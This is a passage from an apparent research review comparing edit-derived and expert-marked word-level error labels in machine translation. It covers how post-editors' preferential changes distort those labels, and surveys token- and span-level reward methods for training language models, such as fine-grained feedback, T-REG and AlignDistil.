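At least 66% of the edit-derived labels in English–German, and 69% in English–Chinese, therefore fell on words that the experts accepted. The overlap is probably below the maximum possible under the table's counts, because the experts also marked some words that the editors had kept. Even at that maximum, the Matthews correlation between the two sets of labels would be only 0.52 for English–German and 0.41 for English–Chinese.

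Yang and colleagues also trained models to predict each kind of label for English–Chinese. On new sentences, a model trained on edit-derived labels reached a correlation of 0.468 with edit-derived labels, but only 0.225 with the experts' marks. A model trained on the marks reached 0.458 with marks and 0.237 with edit-derived labels. The two kinds of label are related, but training a model to predict edits is a poor way to teach it to find errors. This matters for learned rewards such as TLCR's, because its researchers measured the reward's accuracy against held-out edits.

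The difference is even clearer at the sentence level. Of 1,000 sampled English–Chinese translations, 5 had no words labelled as errors when the labels came from edits, compared with 499 when they came from the experts. For English–German, the figures were 78 and 468.

Yang and colleagues describe two main kinds of conflict. In the more intuitive kind, the editor polished an acceptable translation. One Chinese sentence said the speaker was happy "to be asked to speak here". The editor moved the part about being happy to the end and replaced the words for "asked" and "speak" with near-synonyms. The diff marked all these changes as errors, but the experts accepted the original.

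The other kind of conflict arises when an error affects a longer phrase. One translation turned a sentence about a man impaled on hooks into one in which he "was bumped on the hook". The experts marked the whole clause, but the editor changed only the verb and the word for "hook", so the diff left the rest unmarked. Yang and colleagues call such labels fragmented, but they may be an advantage for training a language model. The model went wrong when it chose the verb, and the small words around it would fit a correct translation just as well.

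An earlier version of the paper, *Rethink about the Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation from Human Judgement* (2022), reports that 70.5% of the wrong spans in English–German contain a single word. Edits and expert marks have similar length distributions. Yao and colleagues' rule of never penalizing an isolated changed word would therefore discard many real errors along with harmless edits.

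The size of the gap also depends on what the experts were told to mark. Yang and colleagues told them to mark distorted meaning and bad grammar but to ignore minor mismatches such as synonyms and punctuation. Eval4NLP's annotators could highlight anything that justified a rating below perfect, and the gap there was smaller. Searching for a pair who agreed may also have reduced the number of marks, since two people can agree more easily that a sentence has no errors than on exactly where several errors start and end.

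Still, the definition doesn't seem arbitrary. Translators who had taken no part in the annotation rated two models' predictions from 1 to 5 on 100 sentences per language pair. The model trained on expert marks averaged 3.47 for English–German and 3.81 for English–Chinese, while the model trained on edit-derived labels averaged 2.86 and 2.96.

### Two rules for correcting the labels

Yang and colleagues tried to remove the false labels automatically. They needed far more data than the experts could mark, so they machine-translated the source texts from a large collection of existing human translations and treated the human translations as if they were post-edits. This produces noisier labels than real post-editing does.

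Their tag refinement rule replaces each marked span with the corresponding phrase from the human version and measures the change in perplexity. Perplexity is higher when a language model assigns a text a lower probability. If it rises or falls by less than 1, the rule treats the two phrases as equivalent and removes the label. In the sentence about being asked to speak, replacing the word for "speak" raises perplexity from 20.91 to 21.38, so its label is removed. Replacing "asked" with "invited" changes perplexity by 10.89, so the label on "asked" stays, even though the experts accepted the word.

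The tree-based rule tests whole grammatical units and does not use the diff. A parser divides the translation into phrases and clauses, and the program replaces each one with its counterpart. If a replacement lowers perplexity by more than 3 per word, the rule marks the entire unit as wrong, unless it overlaps a unit with a larger improvement.

To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues trained error-detection models on the automatic labels and then on the experts' marks. The table gives the Matthews correlation with the experts' marks on new sentences.

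| Labels used before the experts' marks | English–German | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.263 | 0.386 |
| Uncorrected labels | 0.248 | 0.391 |
| Labels corrected by tag refinement | 0.275 | 0.404 |
| Labels from the tree-based rule | 0.277 | 0.413 |

Uncorrected labels made the English–German model worse and the English–Chinese model barely better, while corrected labels improved both slightly. When the goal was to predict edits instead of errors, uncorrected labels did better. In English–Chinese, starting with them raised the correlation with edit-derived labels from 0.468 to 0.533, compared with at most 0.486 for corrected labels.

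The corrected labels contain fewer unnecessary edits, so this result supports the repair interpretation. But the models only detect errors, so the result doesn't show that a translation model would improve in the same way.

The rules also leave most of the problem unsolved. Without training on the experts' marks, the best model reached a correlation of only 0.101 for English–German and 0.215 for English–Chinese.

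One reason may be that perplexity measures how natural a text is, not whether it is true. In the answer about the Earth's crust, "oxygen, silicon, and iron" is as natural as the corrected list, so tag refinement could easily remove the label from "iron", even though that word is the error.

### From edits to marks in translation evaluation

In line with these studies, the WMT translation competitions have moved from labels derived from edits towards directly marked errors. Until 2021, WMT's word-level tasks mostly used labels computed from post-edits. In 2022, WMT introduced error marks for several language pairs using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which experts highlight each error and record its type and severity. By 2024, WMT was asking participants to predict error spans "as opposed to binary OK/BAD tasks".

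The 2025 competition used a cheaper method, Error Span Annotation (ESA), for 14 of its 16 language pairs and MQM for the other two (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). In ESA, annotators highlight errors and grade their severity without classifying them, then score the whole translation. Each ESA translation received two sets of annotations. Automatic systems still had difficulty finding the exact spans and fell well short of human performance.

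In a separate task, WMT (2025) gave participants translations with marked errors and asked them to correct the errors "with as few changes as possible". This reversed the usual method, in which marks are derived from edits. Lavie and colleagues found that minimal editing remained difficult even with the errors marked. The systems could improve a translation, but often moved it further from what human translators had written.

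In 2026, the organisers dropped the correction task. WMT (2026) scores all three of its main tasks against human marks, and one of these tasks is to decide whether a translation is free of errors. Edit-derived labels would be nearly useless for this, since editors change almost every sentence. Post-edits now serve as some of the reference translations that participants may consult.

Researchers still use edit-derived labels because they can compute them from any post-edit with almost no extra work. Kanojia and colleagues' 2026 collection has word labels for 79,301 translations, and they computed the labels for 40,685 of these themselves from post-edits. Only 4,490 translations, all English–Hindi, have MQM annotations.

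Kanojia and colleagues also flag translations whose ratings conflict with their edits or word labels, such as a highly rated one with many words marked as wrong. Automatic quality models scored these translations less accurately than others with the same language and human rating. The other signs of difficulty in the paper, including heavy editing, had no such effect once language and rating were matched.

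### How reliable are the marks?

One could object that marks are a poor standard for judging edits, because annotators overlook errors and disagree about where they are. In Eval4NLP, agreement on the translated words was far from perfect, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.45 to 0.67 across four language pairs. An earlier study of detailed MQM marking found even lower agreement, 0.25 to 0.34. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that the error spans of different ESA annotators overlapped by 59%.

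Such figures depend partly on how the spans are compared. Two annotators may highlight the same mistake but include different neighbouring words. *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (2026) argues that some widely used techniques are unsuitable for comparing error spans, and proposes giving partial credit for partial overlap. WMT (2026) adopted this measure and gave minor errors a quarter of the weight of major ones.

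The number of marks also depends on the instructions. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators marked 2.8 errors per passage with the standard ESA interface. They marked 3.5 when given clearer guidelines, a tutorial, and a scoring scale with fewer steps and more detailed descriptions. Some words that earlier annotators left unmarked may therefore have been wrong.

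Zouhar and colleagues also tried showing annotators several translations of a passage together, on the theory that an error in one makes errors in the others easier to notice. When annotators saw three translations at once instead of one, they worked faster, and the average difference between two annotators' scores fell from 20 points to 17 on a 100-point scale. But they marked fewer errors, 1.5 per passage instead of 1.9.

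Missed errors seem unlikely to explain the whole difference in HJQE between the words editors changed and the words experts marked as wrong. Suppose the experts found only 59% of the wrong words, a rough estimate from the overlap in the ESA study. Then about 16% of the words would be wrong in English–German and 28% in English–Chinese. Editors changed 28% and 54%, so at least two fifths of the words they changed would still have been acceptable.

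Random mistakes in marking tend to average out when several people mark the same text. The bias in edits is harder to remove because most editors can improve wording that is already correct. Adding editors would help only where their preferences differ.

Omissions are a better argument for edits, because an edit shows what was missing and one place where it could go. Eval4NLP's annotators could only highlight the untranslated words in the source text, and WMT's 2026 format records whether a passage has an omission and how serious it is, but not where it occurs. In the English–German training data, 5,483 gaps between words counted as errors according to the edits, but only 640 according to the experts. Yang and colleagues explain that the experts tended to treat missing text as part of a nearby error and mark the surrounding words.

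A training method could therefore combine marks and edits by penalizing only the changed words that annotators also marked, while still rewarding necessary insertions from the correction. This would avoid penalizing words that one editor changed only as a matter of taste, but annotators would also have to judge which insertions were necessary.

HJQE and *MLQE-PE* provide expert marks and post-edits for the same translations, and the models that produced those translations are public, so researchers could directly test whether the marks are better training labels than the edits. They could fine-tune each model with penalties on the edited words, on the marked words, and on the same numbers of randomly chosen words. If the marks are better labels, penalties on the marked words should produce the best translations, even though far fewer words are marked than edited.

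## How much the edits depend on the editor

If changed words show where a text went wrong, competent editors should mostly change the same words. Koponen and Salmi (2017), in *Post-editing quality*, compared how five translation students corrected the same English–Finnish machine translation. In a notice about publishing readers' names, the system had translated "unless you ask us not to" as "paitsi jos pyydätte meitä olemaan", which means "except if you ask us to be". All five students tried to repair this phrase.

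| Correction, in English | "you ask" (pyydätte) | "us" (meitä) | "to be" (olemaan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| except if you ask us not to publish | changed | kept | kept |
| except if you ask us without using | kept | kept | changed |
| except if you ask that we not use it | kept | changed | changed |
| except if you forbid it | changed | changed | changed |
| except if you specifically forbid it | changed | changed | changed |

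No word was changed by all five students. The first student corrected the meaning by adding one word, and also changed "you ask" from plural to singular, which Koponen and Salmi count as stylistic. A penalty computed from this student's edits would apply only to the stylistic change.

Two editors can correct the same grammatical error differently and both be right. In "The dog chase the cat", one might change "dog" to "dogs" and another "chase" to "chases". For *How Far are We from Fully Automatic High Quality Grammatical Error Correction?*, Bryant and Ng (2015) collected corrections of the same learner essays from ten people. They scored each person against the other nine, using whichever of the nine matched best on each sentence. The average $F_{0.5}$ was about 73 out of 100. An edit counted only if it matched in both place and wording, so agreement on place alone was probably higher.

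The edits also depend on the instructions the editor is given. *Reassessing the Goals of Grammatical Error Correction* (Sakaguchi, Napoles and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes minimal edits, which make a sentence grammatical, from fluency edits, which make it sound natural to a native speaker. It argues that minimal edits often leave sentences that native speakers would not find acceptable. A word that an editor would keep when asked for minimal edits can therefore count as an error when the editor is asked for fluency edits.

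### Professionals editing the same texts

Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, studied 42 professional translators. In the main task, 12 of them corrected machine translations from English into Italian, and another 12 corrected translations from English into Dutch. The texts were biomedical abstracts and social media posts.

Each translator worked without highlights or with one of three kinds. "Oracle" highlights marked text that at least two of three earlier translators had changed. "Supervised" highlights came from XCOMET-XXL, a model trained on human error annotations, and "unsupervised" highlights came from the translation system's uncertainty.

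Sarti and colleagues timed the translators beforehand and assigned one fast, one average and one slow translator to each condition for each language. Their figures by speed group therefore show how much each individual edited without highlights. The table gives the share of characters changed.

| Text | Fast translator | Average translator | Slow translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, biomedical | 1% | 5% | 2% |
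| Italian, social media | 7% | 14% | 5% |
| Dutch, biomedical | 2% | 19% | 10% |
| Dutch, social media | 7% | 32% | 18% |

All six translators changed more in the social media posts, but the amount of editing varied at least as much between translators as between kinds of text. In the Dutch biomedical texts, the average-speed translator changed about nine times as much as the fast one. Even if the two agreed on every change the fast translator made, those changes would make up only about a tenth of the other's edits.

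*Machine Translation Post-editing and Effort* (Koponen, 2016) reports that post-editors differ in how much they change and how they plan their edits. *DivEMT* (2022) found that edit rates varied widely with the target language and translation system, and that editing effort seemed largely unrelated to automatic quality scores.

Editors who change different amounts of text could still agree about which places most need attention. Sarti and colleagues compared the oracle highlights, which mark text that at least two of three earlier translators had changed, with the edits of translators who never saw the highlights. The highlights covered 15% of the Italian text but contained 55% of the changed characters. For Dutch, the figures were 20% and 40%. Editors therefore agree on places far more often than chance would predict, though 45% of the changed characters in Italian and 60% in Dutch fell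 outside the highlights.

Sarti and colleagues also report 73% agreement on edited characters between the four conditions, and conclude that edits are generally uniform. Each condition had three translators, so this figure can hide differences like those in the table between individual translators.

### Whether highlights move the edits

The next table shows the share of characters that translators changed inside and outside the oracle highlights. "Hidden" means the translators worked without highlights, and "shown" means they saw the oracle highlights.

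| Language | Inside, hidden | Inside, shown | Outside, hidden | Outside, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 18% | 37% | 3% | 8% |
| Dutch | 28% | 26% | 11% | 6% |

Italian translators who saw highlights edited more than those who didn't, both inside and outside the highlighted text. Dutch translators who saw them changed about as much inside the highlights but roughly half as much outside, as if they assumed they could leave the rest alone. The other two kinds of highlight produced similar patterns. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural factors may contribute. However, different people worked with and without highlights, and individuals vary so much that groups of three could easily differ by chance.

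If the effect is real, the editing software can influence which words a diff labels as wrong. If a tool marks suspicious words and then collects the user's edits as training data, that data would partly reflect which words the tool marked.

### More editing did not mean fewer errors

Another six translators for each language marked the errors in 148 segments, in both the machine translation and the edited versions. The table gives the average number of errors left after each translator's edits, with major errors in brackets. The edit rates come from the whole main task.

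| Version | Italian: characters changed | Italian: errors left | Dutch: characters changed | Dutch: errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | – | 150 (55) | – | 134 (39) |
| No highlights | 5% | 98 (19) | 14% | 101 (24) |
| Oracle | 12% | 44 (6) | 10% | 120 (32) |
| Unsupervised | 13% | 119 (42) | 11% | 84 (18) |
| Supervised | 16% | 99 (28) | 9% | 134 (30) |

Italian translators with supervised highlights changed three times as much text as those without highlights, but left about the same number of errors, including more major ones. Most of their extra edits evidently either fixed nothing the annotators considered an error or introduced as many errors as they fixed. The oracle highlights were much more useful in Italian, but not in Dutch.

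Sarti and colleagues also planted 13 critical errors in the translations. One reversed a medical finding by deleting the "no" from "No significant differences were found", and another replaced the name of an enzyme. Translators without highlights edited only 44% of the planted errors, while those with highlights edited between 60% and 63%. Three of the six translators without highlights missed the deleted "no". Editors can therefore miss errors that are more serious than the ones they fix.

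### Sorting edits into necessary and preferential

Translation researchers have tried to measure how many edits a text needed. In a 2013 thesis, de Almeida called a change essential if the sentence would be ungrammatical or inaccurate without it, and preferential if not. Ten people edited technical texts in French and ten in Brazilian Portuguese. According to Koponen and Salmi, preferential changes made up 16% to 25% of the cases, depending on the language. The editors failed to make an essential change in 11% to 15% of cases.

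Koponen and Salmi found a higher share of unnecessary edits among their five students, 271 of 679 (40%), even though the instructions were to use as much of the machine translation as possible and to restructure sentences only if the meaning was wrong or unclear. They judged an edit necessary if the sentence needed it to be comprehensible, grammatical or accurate.

The student who edited least had the highest share of edits that were both correct and necessary, at 64%, but also accounted for more than half of the necessary edits that the group missed. The student who edited most made the most unnecessary changes that introduced errors. An editor who makes few changes may therefore make the penalties more accurate but leave more errors unlabelled.

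These shares depend on how researchers treat knock-on edits. In Finnish, replacing one verb with another can force changes to the endings of nearby nouns. Koponen and Salmi counted such a change as unnecessary if the editor could have avoided it, such as by choosing a different verb. Unavoidable knock-on edits presumably count as necessary, although the original endings were correct for the original verb. The share of edits that corrected an error is therefore probably lower than the share counted as necessary.

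Koponen, Salmi and Nikulin (2019) extended the analysis to 33 students and output from three kinds of translation system. For most of the texts, two researchers independently judged whether each edit was necessary. They agreed about 90% of the time, against roughly 50% expected by chance, so people can judge necessity fairly consistently once they have settled the rules. Of the 5,138 edits, 45% were unnecessary, but the share depended strongly on the kind of edit.

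| Kind of edit | Unnecessary, neural system | Unnecessary, all three systems |
|---|---|---|
| Word added | 29% | 29% |
| Word replaced | 37% | 41% |
| Word form changed | 34% | 42% |
| Word moved | 60% | 54% |
| Word deleted | 45% | 66% |

Additions were the most reliable sign of a real problem, which suggests that a diff-based method's rewards for added words are more trustworthy than its penalties for deleted ones. The results also support not penalizing moved words.

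The high figure for deletions comes mostly from a rule-based system, which included pronouns that Finnish speakers can omit. That system also used the plural "you" throughout, while another used the singular. Each student received a text that combined all three systems' output, so some edits only made the pronouns consistent. Edits to a single system's output would probably include fewer such changes.

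The students' choices of where to edit also varied. Koponen et al. divided the text into 165 short phrases and counted how many students changed each one. For 42 phrases in the neural system's output, all the students or all but one made a change. For at least 71, no more than one did. The students split on about 50 phrases, more than the 42 that nearly everyone changed. At the extreme, only one of the 33 students replaced the Finnish word for "how" with a synonym.

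Having several editors revise each output and penalizing only the words that most of them change would filter out individual preferences, but it would require several times as much editing.

### Why editors change acceptable text

Nitzke and Gros, in a chapter of *Translation Revision and Post-editing*, call changes that go beyond the guidelines "over-editing". They describe an experiment by Mellinger and Shreve (2016) with translation memories, databases that suggest stored translations of similar sentences. Nine participants were told to leave a suggestion alone if it needed no change. They changed 60% of the correct suggestions and 74% of the incorrect ones, so an edit was only about 1.2 times as likely when the suggestion was wrong.

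Mellinger and Shreve's explanation is that translators already have their own version in mind and tend to change the suggestion to match it. Being asked to compare two texts may also encourage people to look for mistakes. If so, the same could easily happen when people review a language model's answer, particularly if they could have written it themselves. These tendencies would also explain why asking for minimal edits helps less than one might hope, and why the correctors in Kreutzer and colleagues' study left almost no sentence unchanged.

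### What a model learns from mixed edits

Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Confident but Wrong*, used professional post-edits to train models to correct English–Sinhala machine translations. The post-editors could make stylistic changes but did not have to. GPT-5.2 classified 200 of the corrections in literary texts and labelled 49.5% of them purely stylistic. As a check, three native speakers classified 100 of the literary corrections and agreed with one another fairly well (Fleiss' kappa of 0.70).

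After training on the literary corrections, all three models did worse than leaving the machine translation unchanged. For the smallest Gemma 3 model tested, the edit rate against the professionals' versions rose from 24.98 to 25.85. Of 200 sentences that the professionals had changed, the model copied 71.5% word for word and matched the professional's version in only 4%. On news and Wikipedia texts, where the professionals' edits were more consistent, the model's edits reduced the edit rate.

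This fits the idea that preferential edits make poor training data, but there are other possible reasons. The literary training set was less than half the size of either of the others. The score also counts any departure from one professional's wording as an error, even an equally good stylistic change. Wijesiri and colleagues tried filtering the training data to make the edits more consistent, but this did not solve the problem. A good filter should have helped if preferential edits were the only cause, though filtering also leaves less data.

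They then tested whether the model's confidence could separate useful edits from needless ones. As the model wrote its correction, they lowered the probability of any token $y$ that did not appear near the same place in the machine translation:

$$\hat p(y)\propto p(y)\,e^{-\lambda d(y)}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the model's original probability, $d(y)$ is 1 for a token that departs from the machine translation and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If some of the model's edits were useful, a moderate penalty should have produced a better score than either free editing or copying. On the literary texts, the score improved only as the model came closer to copying everything.

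Relaxing the penalty where the model seemed confident made the results worse. The edit rate was 24.98 with a fixed penalty, 25.37 when the penalty depended on the probability of copying, and 25.72 when it depended on how evenly the model spread its probability over possible tokens. The model was evidently as confident in needless edits as in useful ones.

Methods that base rewards on a rewriter's probabilities, such as Chen and colleagues' RLMEC, could penalize acceptable words. The risk is probably smaller in mathematics than in prose, because a correct solution leaves less room for stylistic edits.

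The smallest model also had trouble recognizing small problems. Wijesiri and colleagues trained it to first predict how much editing a sentence needed and then correct the sentence. It chose "minor" for only 0.1% of sentences, although 20.9% belonged in that category, and it labelled 90% of the minor cases "major".

### When style is the target

Preferential edits are a nuisance when the goal is to remove errors, but a developer who wants better prose may want them. The criteria in the translation studies would class removing a cliché as unnecessary, because a cliché is neither false nor ungrammatical.

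In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained a reward model on 1,282 paragraphs that language models had written and professional writers had edited. The paragraphs came from their 2024 study, which found that models from different families share habits such as clichés, overly ornate prose and unnecessary exposition. Each paragraph had about eight edits and a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing.

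The reward model gives each paragraph a single score, so it doesn't use the positions of the edits. To test whether it had learned the value of individual edits, Chakrabarty and colleagues applied the edits to test paragraphs one at a time. The median score rose by 0.2 with each edit, even though the training data included only paragraphs with no edits or all of them. This suggests that a reward model can learn the value of small changes without labels for each word. But the score could also rise because each edit makes the text look less like a language model wrote it, whether or not the edit improves the writing.

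Tests on other data show that the reward model learned something about writing quality beyond how to recognize AI text. When people had written both texts in a pair, the reward model agreed with experts 67.3% of the time, compared with 47.3% for an AI detector. The reward model also chose the better text in 99.8% of pairs that set human writing against AI writing, but this is weak evidence that it can judge quality, because the detector scored 100% on the same test.

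Chakrabarty and colleagues also trained language models to imitate the professionals' editing, then generated 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts. They discarded versions that the reward model scored below the draft. On average, nine experienced writers ranked the draft 2.26, a randomly chosen edited version 2.09 and the version with the highest reward 1.58, where 1 is the best of the three. Imitating the edits alone improved the drafts slightly, and most of the gain came from using the reward to choose among the edited versions.

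An individual writer agreed with the reward model 55% of the time when two scores were within half a point, and 80% of the time when they were more than three points apart. On a test based on ordinary users' choices between chatbot answers, the reward model scored 51.0%, about the same as guessing. Those choices may depend on usefulness or accuracy as well as style, but the result suggests that a reward learned from professional writers' edits may not suit a general audience, so developers still have to decide whose taste their model should follow.

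### The tastes of language models

Many of the training methods described earlier use a language model as the editor, so that model's preferences matter. In the test of human against AI writing, GPT-4o chose the human text only 7.5% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. In one example, a language model preferred an AI-written paragraph to one by Annie Ernaux, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature. The later model o3 chose the human text 67.7% of the time, so this bias varies between models.

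These results are about judging, and a model might behave differently when editing. But a model that prefers AI prose would probably make preferential edits that move text toward it, and training on its edits would then strengthen the habits that professional writers remove. Having several language models edit each response and keeping only the changes they agree on might not prevent this, because models from different families share many of the same habits.

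## Credit from marked spans and from models, without a diff

A developer can avoid an editor's habits by having people mark the faulty parts of a response without rewriting it, or by computing credit from a language model's probabilities. Both approaches give dense credit, meaning separate feedback for many parts of a response.

### A separate reward for each kind of error

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had workers mark errors in a small model's answers to factual questions. The workers highlighted irrelevant or repetitive text and claims that the supplied passages did not support. Missing information has no span to highlight, so the workers judged it for the answer as a whole.

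Two workers rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended. They agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error, or a part of a sentence something irrelevant. Wu and colleagues therefore trained one reward model for each kind of error and scored segments instead of tokens. Leaving out the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the reward for token $t$ is

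$$r_t=\sum_k\sum_j \mathbb{1}(t=T_j^k)\,w_k\,R_k(x,y,j)$$

Here $R_k$ is the reward model for error type $k$, $w_k$ is its weight, and $T_j^k$ is the last token of segment $j$. A token in the middle of a segment gets no reward of its own, so PPO has to use its value function to assign credit to that token.

Annotators compared this model with one trained by PPO on ordinary preferences. They rated the new model's answer better for 30.5% of questions and worse for 24.5%, with ties for the rest. Marking the errors took about six minutes per question, the same as ranking four answers.

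Some of this gain probably comes from better labels rather than from their location in the text. The reward model trained on preferences picked the better answer 57.2% of the time, while the model for missing information, which also scores whole answers, reached 70.9%.

Another experiment by Wu and colleagues better isolates the effect of where the reward falls. They trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using a classifier that scores toxicity from 0 to 1. One version gave a single reward at the end, and the other rewarded each sentence by how much it lowered the score. The sentence rewards add up to the single reward, apart from a constant, so the versions differed only in where the reward fell. The average toxicity of the most toxic of four samples fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with sentence rewards. The texts were at most 48 tokens long, and the same classifier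 provided the rewards and measured the result.

In *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) learn sentence rewards from ordinary preference pairs, without any marks. They also define a sentence's reward as the change in score it causes. With equal weights, these changes would add up to a score for the whole response, so the reward model learns a weight for each sentence. This model did 2.7% better than a whole-response model on RewardBench, a test of reward models.

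### Marked segments instead of pairs

Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2024), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, applied marks directly in a loss. Annotators divided 16,000 image descriptions into accurate, inaccurate and "analysis" segments, the last being subjective remarks about the scene. The loss for a segment $s$ that follows context $h$ is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(\pm\beta r),\qquad r=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s\mid h)}$$

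with a plus sign for accurate segments and a minus sign for inaccurate ones. The loss needs no second response. Its penalty also fades once a segment has become much less likely than under the reference model, unlike FIGA's penalty, which has no limit.

On 50 new images, the share of accurate words rose from 71% to 83%, so hallucinations fell by 41%. Gunjal and colleagues did not compare their loss with ordinary DPO.

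They also tried penalizing the analysis segments. Accuracy fell to 70%, or to 58% with more random sampling, compared with 75% when they ignored those segments. They suspect that the segments usually came last, so penalizing them made the model keep writing after it had run out of accurate things to describe. An editor who always cuts a closing remark would create similar labels.

The trained model's descriptions became slightly more generic. A mark identifies what to avoid without supplying a better word, and a model can avoid marked errors by being vague.

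### Marking first, then rewriting

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) combines marks with edits. Four annotators read pairs of long answers that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had written about a document, such as a news article or a restaurant review. They highlighted spans they liked or disliked and ticked reasons from a list.

The same language model then rewrote each answer in steps, fixing one disliked span at a time from left to right. This gives a chain of versions $a^0, a^1,\dots,a^*$, from the original to the full rewrite. Each adjacent pair becomes a training pair, with the later version preferred. The data contain 277 answers and 1,303 steps. Marking two answers and choosing the better one took 455 seconds on average, 9% longer than choosing alone.

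Rewriting spans from left to right helps assign credit. When the model rewrites the third span, both versions in the pair already contain the corrections to the first two. Training therefore compares the old and new wording after the same corrected text, which is the remedy for knock-on edits suggested in the discussion of DPO.

The drawback is that the intermediate versions can be inconsistent. In the answer about the Earth's crust, correcting only the list gives a version that lists aluminium and then explains iron, and the first pair trains the model to prefer this version to the original. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that inconsistency may make intermediate versions worse. They let the model adjust the text around a span to keep it coherent, but this can put knock-on edits back into the pair.

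The table shows how the resulting models did in comparisons with one another. Elo is a rating computed from wins and losses.

| Training data | Pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| Imitation of the full rewrites | – | 1377 | 1353 |
| Two answers ranked by people | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and full rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
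| Adjacent versions, sampled | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Adjacent versions, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

The model trained on all adjacent versions has a statistically significant lead of 169 points over the one trained on ranked answers, which on the usual Elo scale means it would win about 73% of the time. Its 22-point lead over the model trained on full rewrites is not statistically significant and means it would win 53% of the time.

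With the same number of pairs, adjacent versions did slightly better than full rewrites when people judged and slightly worse when the model judged. Making each pair differ in only one place therefore brought no measurable benefit. Most of the gain came from having corrected text to compare with the original, as in the experiments with weighted losses.

Unlike the model trained on ranked answers, the models trained on edits had first learned to imitate the full rewrites. This difference probably matters little, because imitation alone left the ratings unchanged. CH-Wang and colleagues also chose the best loss for each kind of data. Plain DPO could fail catastrophically on adjacent versions, as the theory of lightly edited pairs would predict, and a loss designed for similar responses worked better. None of the losses they tried gives extra weight to the marked or changed tokens.

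Because annotators mark spans before the model edits them, the model should need to change only text that a person objected to. This limits the model's preferential edits, but the marks can still reflect the annotators' taste. Annotators disliked spans for reasons that included wordiness, tone and simple disagreement, and their agreement on exact spans was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that annotators did not have to mark every fault, so one might well have accepted another's marks.

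The model also chooses the replacement wording. In one published example, it turned a sentence about a diner's wish for more nacho toppings into two longer ones, ending with "a broader expectation for attention to detail in nacho preparation", which a professional editor might have cut. The experiment did not include a model that rewrote its answers without marks, so we can't tell how much of the improvement depended on the annotators.

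### Rewards from two opposite prompts

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, compute token rewards without marks or edits. They put a response into two prompts, one asking the model to rewrite it to be better and the other to be worse. The model never writes the new versions. Instead, a program computes the probability of each token in the existing response under both prompts, $p_b$ and $p_w$. The token's reward is

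$$\hat r_t=\sigma\Big(\log\frac{p_b}{p_w}\Big)-0.5=\frac{p_b}{p_b+p_w}-0.5$$

If "iron" in the list has a probability of 0.2 under the "better" prompt and 0.6 under the "worse" one, its reward is −0.25. Suppose the later "Iron" has a probability of 0.95 under both prompts, because the list before it already contains iron in both cases. Its reward is then 0, so the formula can avoid penalizing knock-on words without an extra rule. It also avoids penalizing "fake" if the model is equally likely to keep that word in a better version and a worse one.

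The method depends on the model's knowledge and preferences. If the model hasn't learned what the third element is, "iron" may be equally likely under both prompts. The prompts also list verbosity and coherence as aspects of quality, so the model's stylistic preferences can still affect the rewards.

Zhou and colleagues keep DPO's comparison between whole responses and add a loss based on these rewards. The added loss raises the log-probability of tokens with positive rewards and lowers that of tokens with negative ones, in both responses. The table gives win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the AlpacaEval 2 rates corrected for length.

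| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.0% | 35.9% |
| DPO and imitation of the whole preferred response | 46.0% | 32.7% |
| DPO and token rewards from a DPO model | 49.8% | 36.9% |
| DPO and token rewards from the two prompts | 50.8% | 40.3% |

The second row shows that extra training on the preferred text does not explain the gain. On Gemma-2-9B, the two-prompt rewards added only 1.4 and 1.6 points to plain DPO. Zhou and colleagues did not shuffle the rewards among tokens, which would have tested more directly whether their location matters. They note that no benchmark exists for the accuracy of token-level rewards, so they show three examples. In one, the prompt asked for a capital letter only at the start of a word, but the response was all in capitals. Their model assigned the response a negative reward, while plain DPO assigned it a positive one.

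### Turning preferences into a target for each token

DPO's log-ratios can serve as token-level credit, as Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues showed. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlignDistil*, use this to build a target for every token. They train one DPO model on preference pairs and another on the same pairs with the preferences reversed. At each position, the two models' logits, $z^+$ and $z^-$, combine into

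$$z^*=z^++\alpha_t\,(z^+-z^-)$$

where $\alpha_t$ is larger where the two models' predictions differ more. The language model then learns to match the probabilities that $z^*$ implies. If the DPO model scores "aluminium" 0.5 above "iron" and the reversed model scores it 0.5 below, then with $\alpha_t=1$ the target puts it 1.5 above. The target covers the whole vocabulary, so it favours a replacement as well as discouraging the token the model wrote.

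Zhang and colleagues prove that when a constant weight replaces $\alpha_t$, matching such a target is equivalent to maximizing the DPO reward while staying close to a reference model. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, their method had a length-controlled win rate of 19.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 14.4% for DPO and 18.1% for PPO.

They also trained the model on the same underlying reward in three forms. The reward rose most slowly with one score for the whole response. It rose faster with a score for each written token, and more than twice as fast as that with the target over the whole vocabulary. The test measures how quickly the model learned to earn the reward, which may not match how good its answers became. All the models had about 1.5 billion parameters.

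### Scoring the same response with and without feedback

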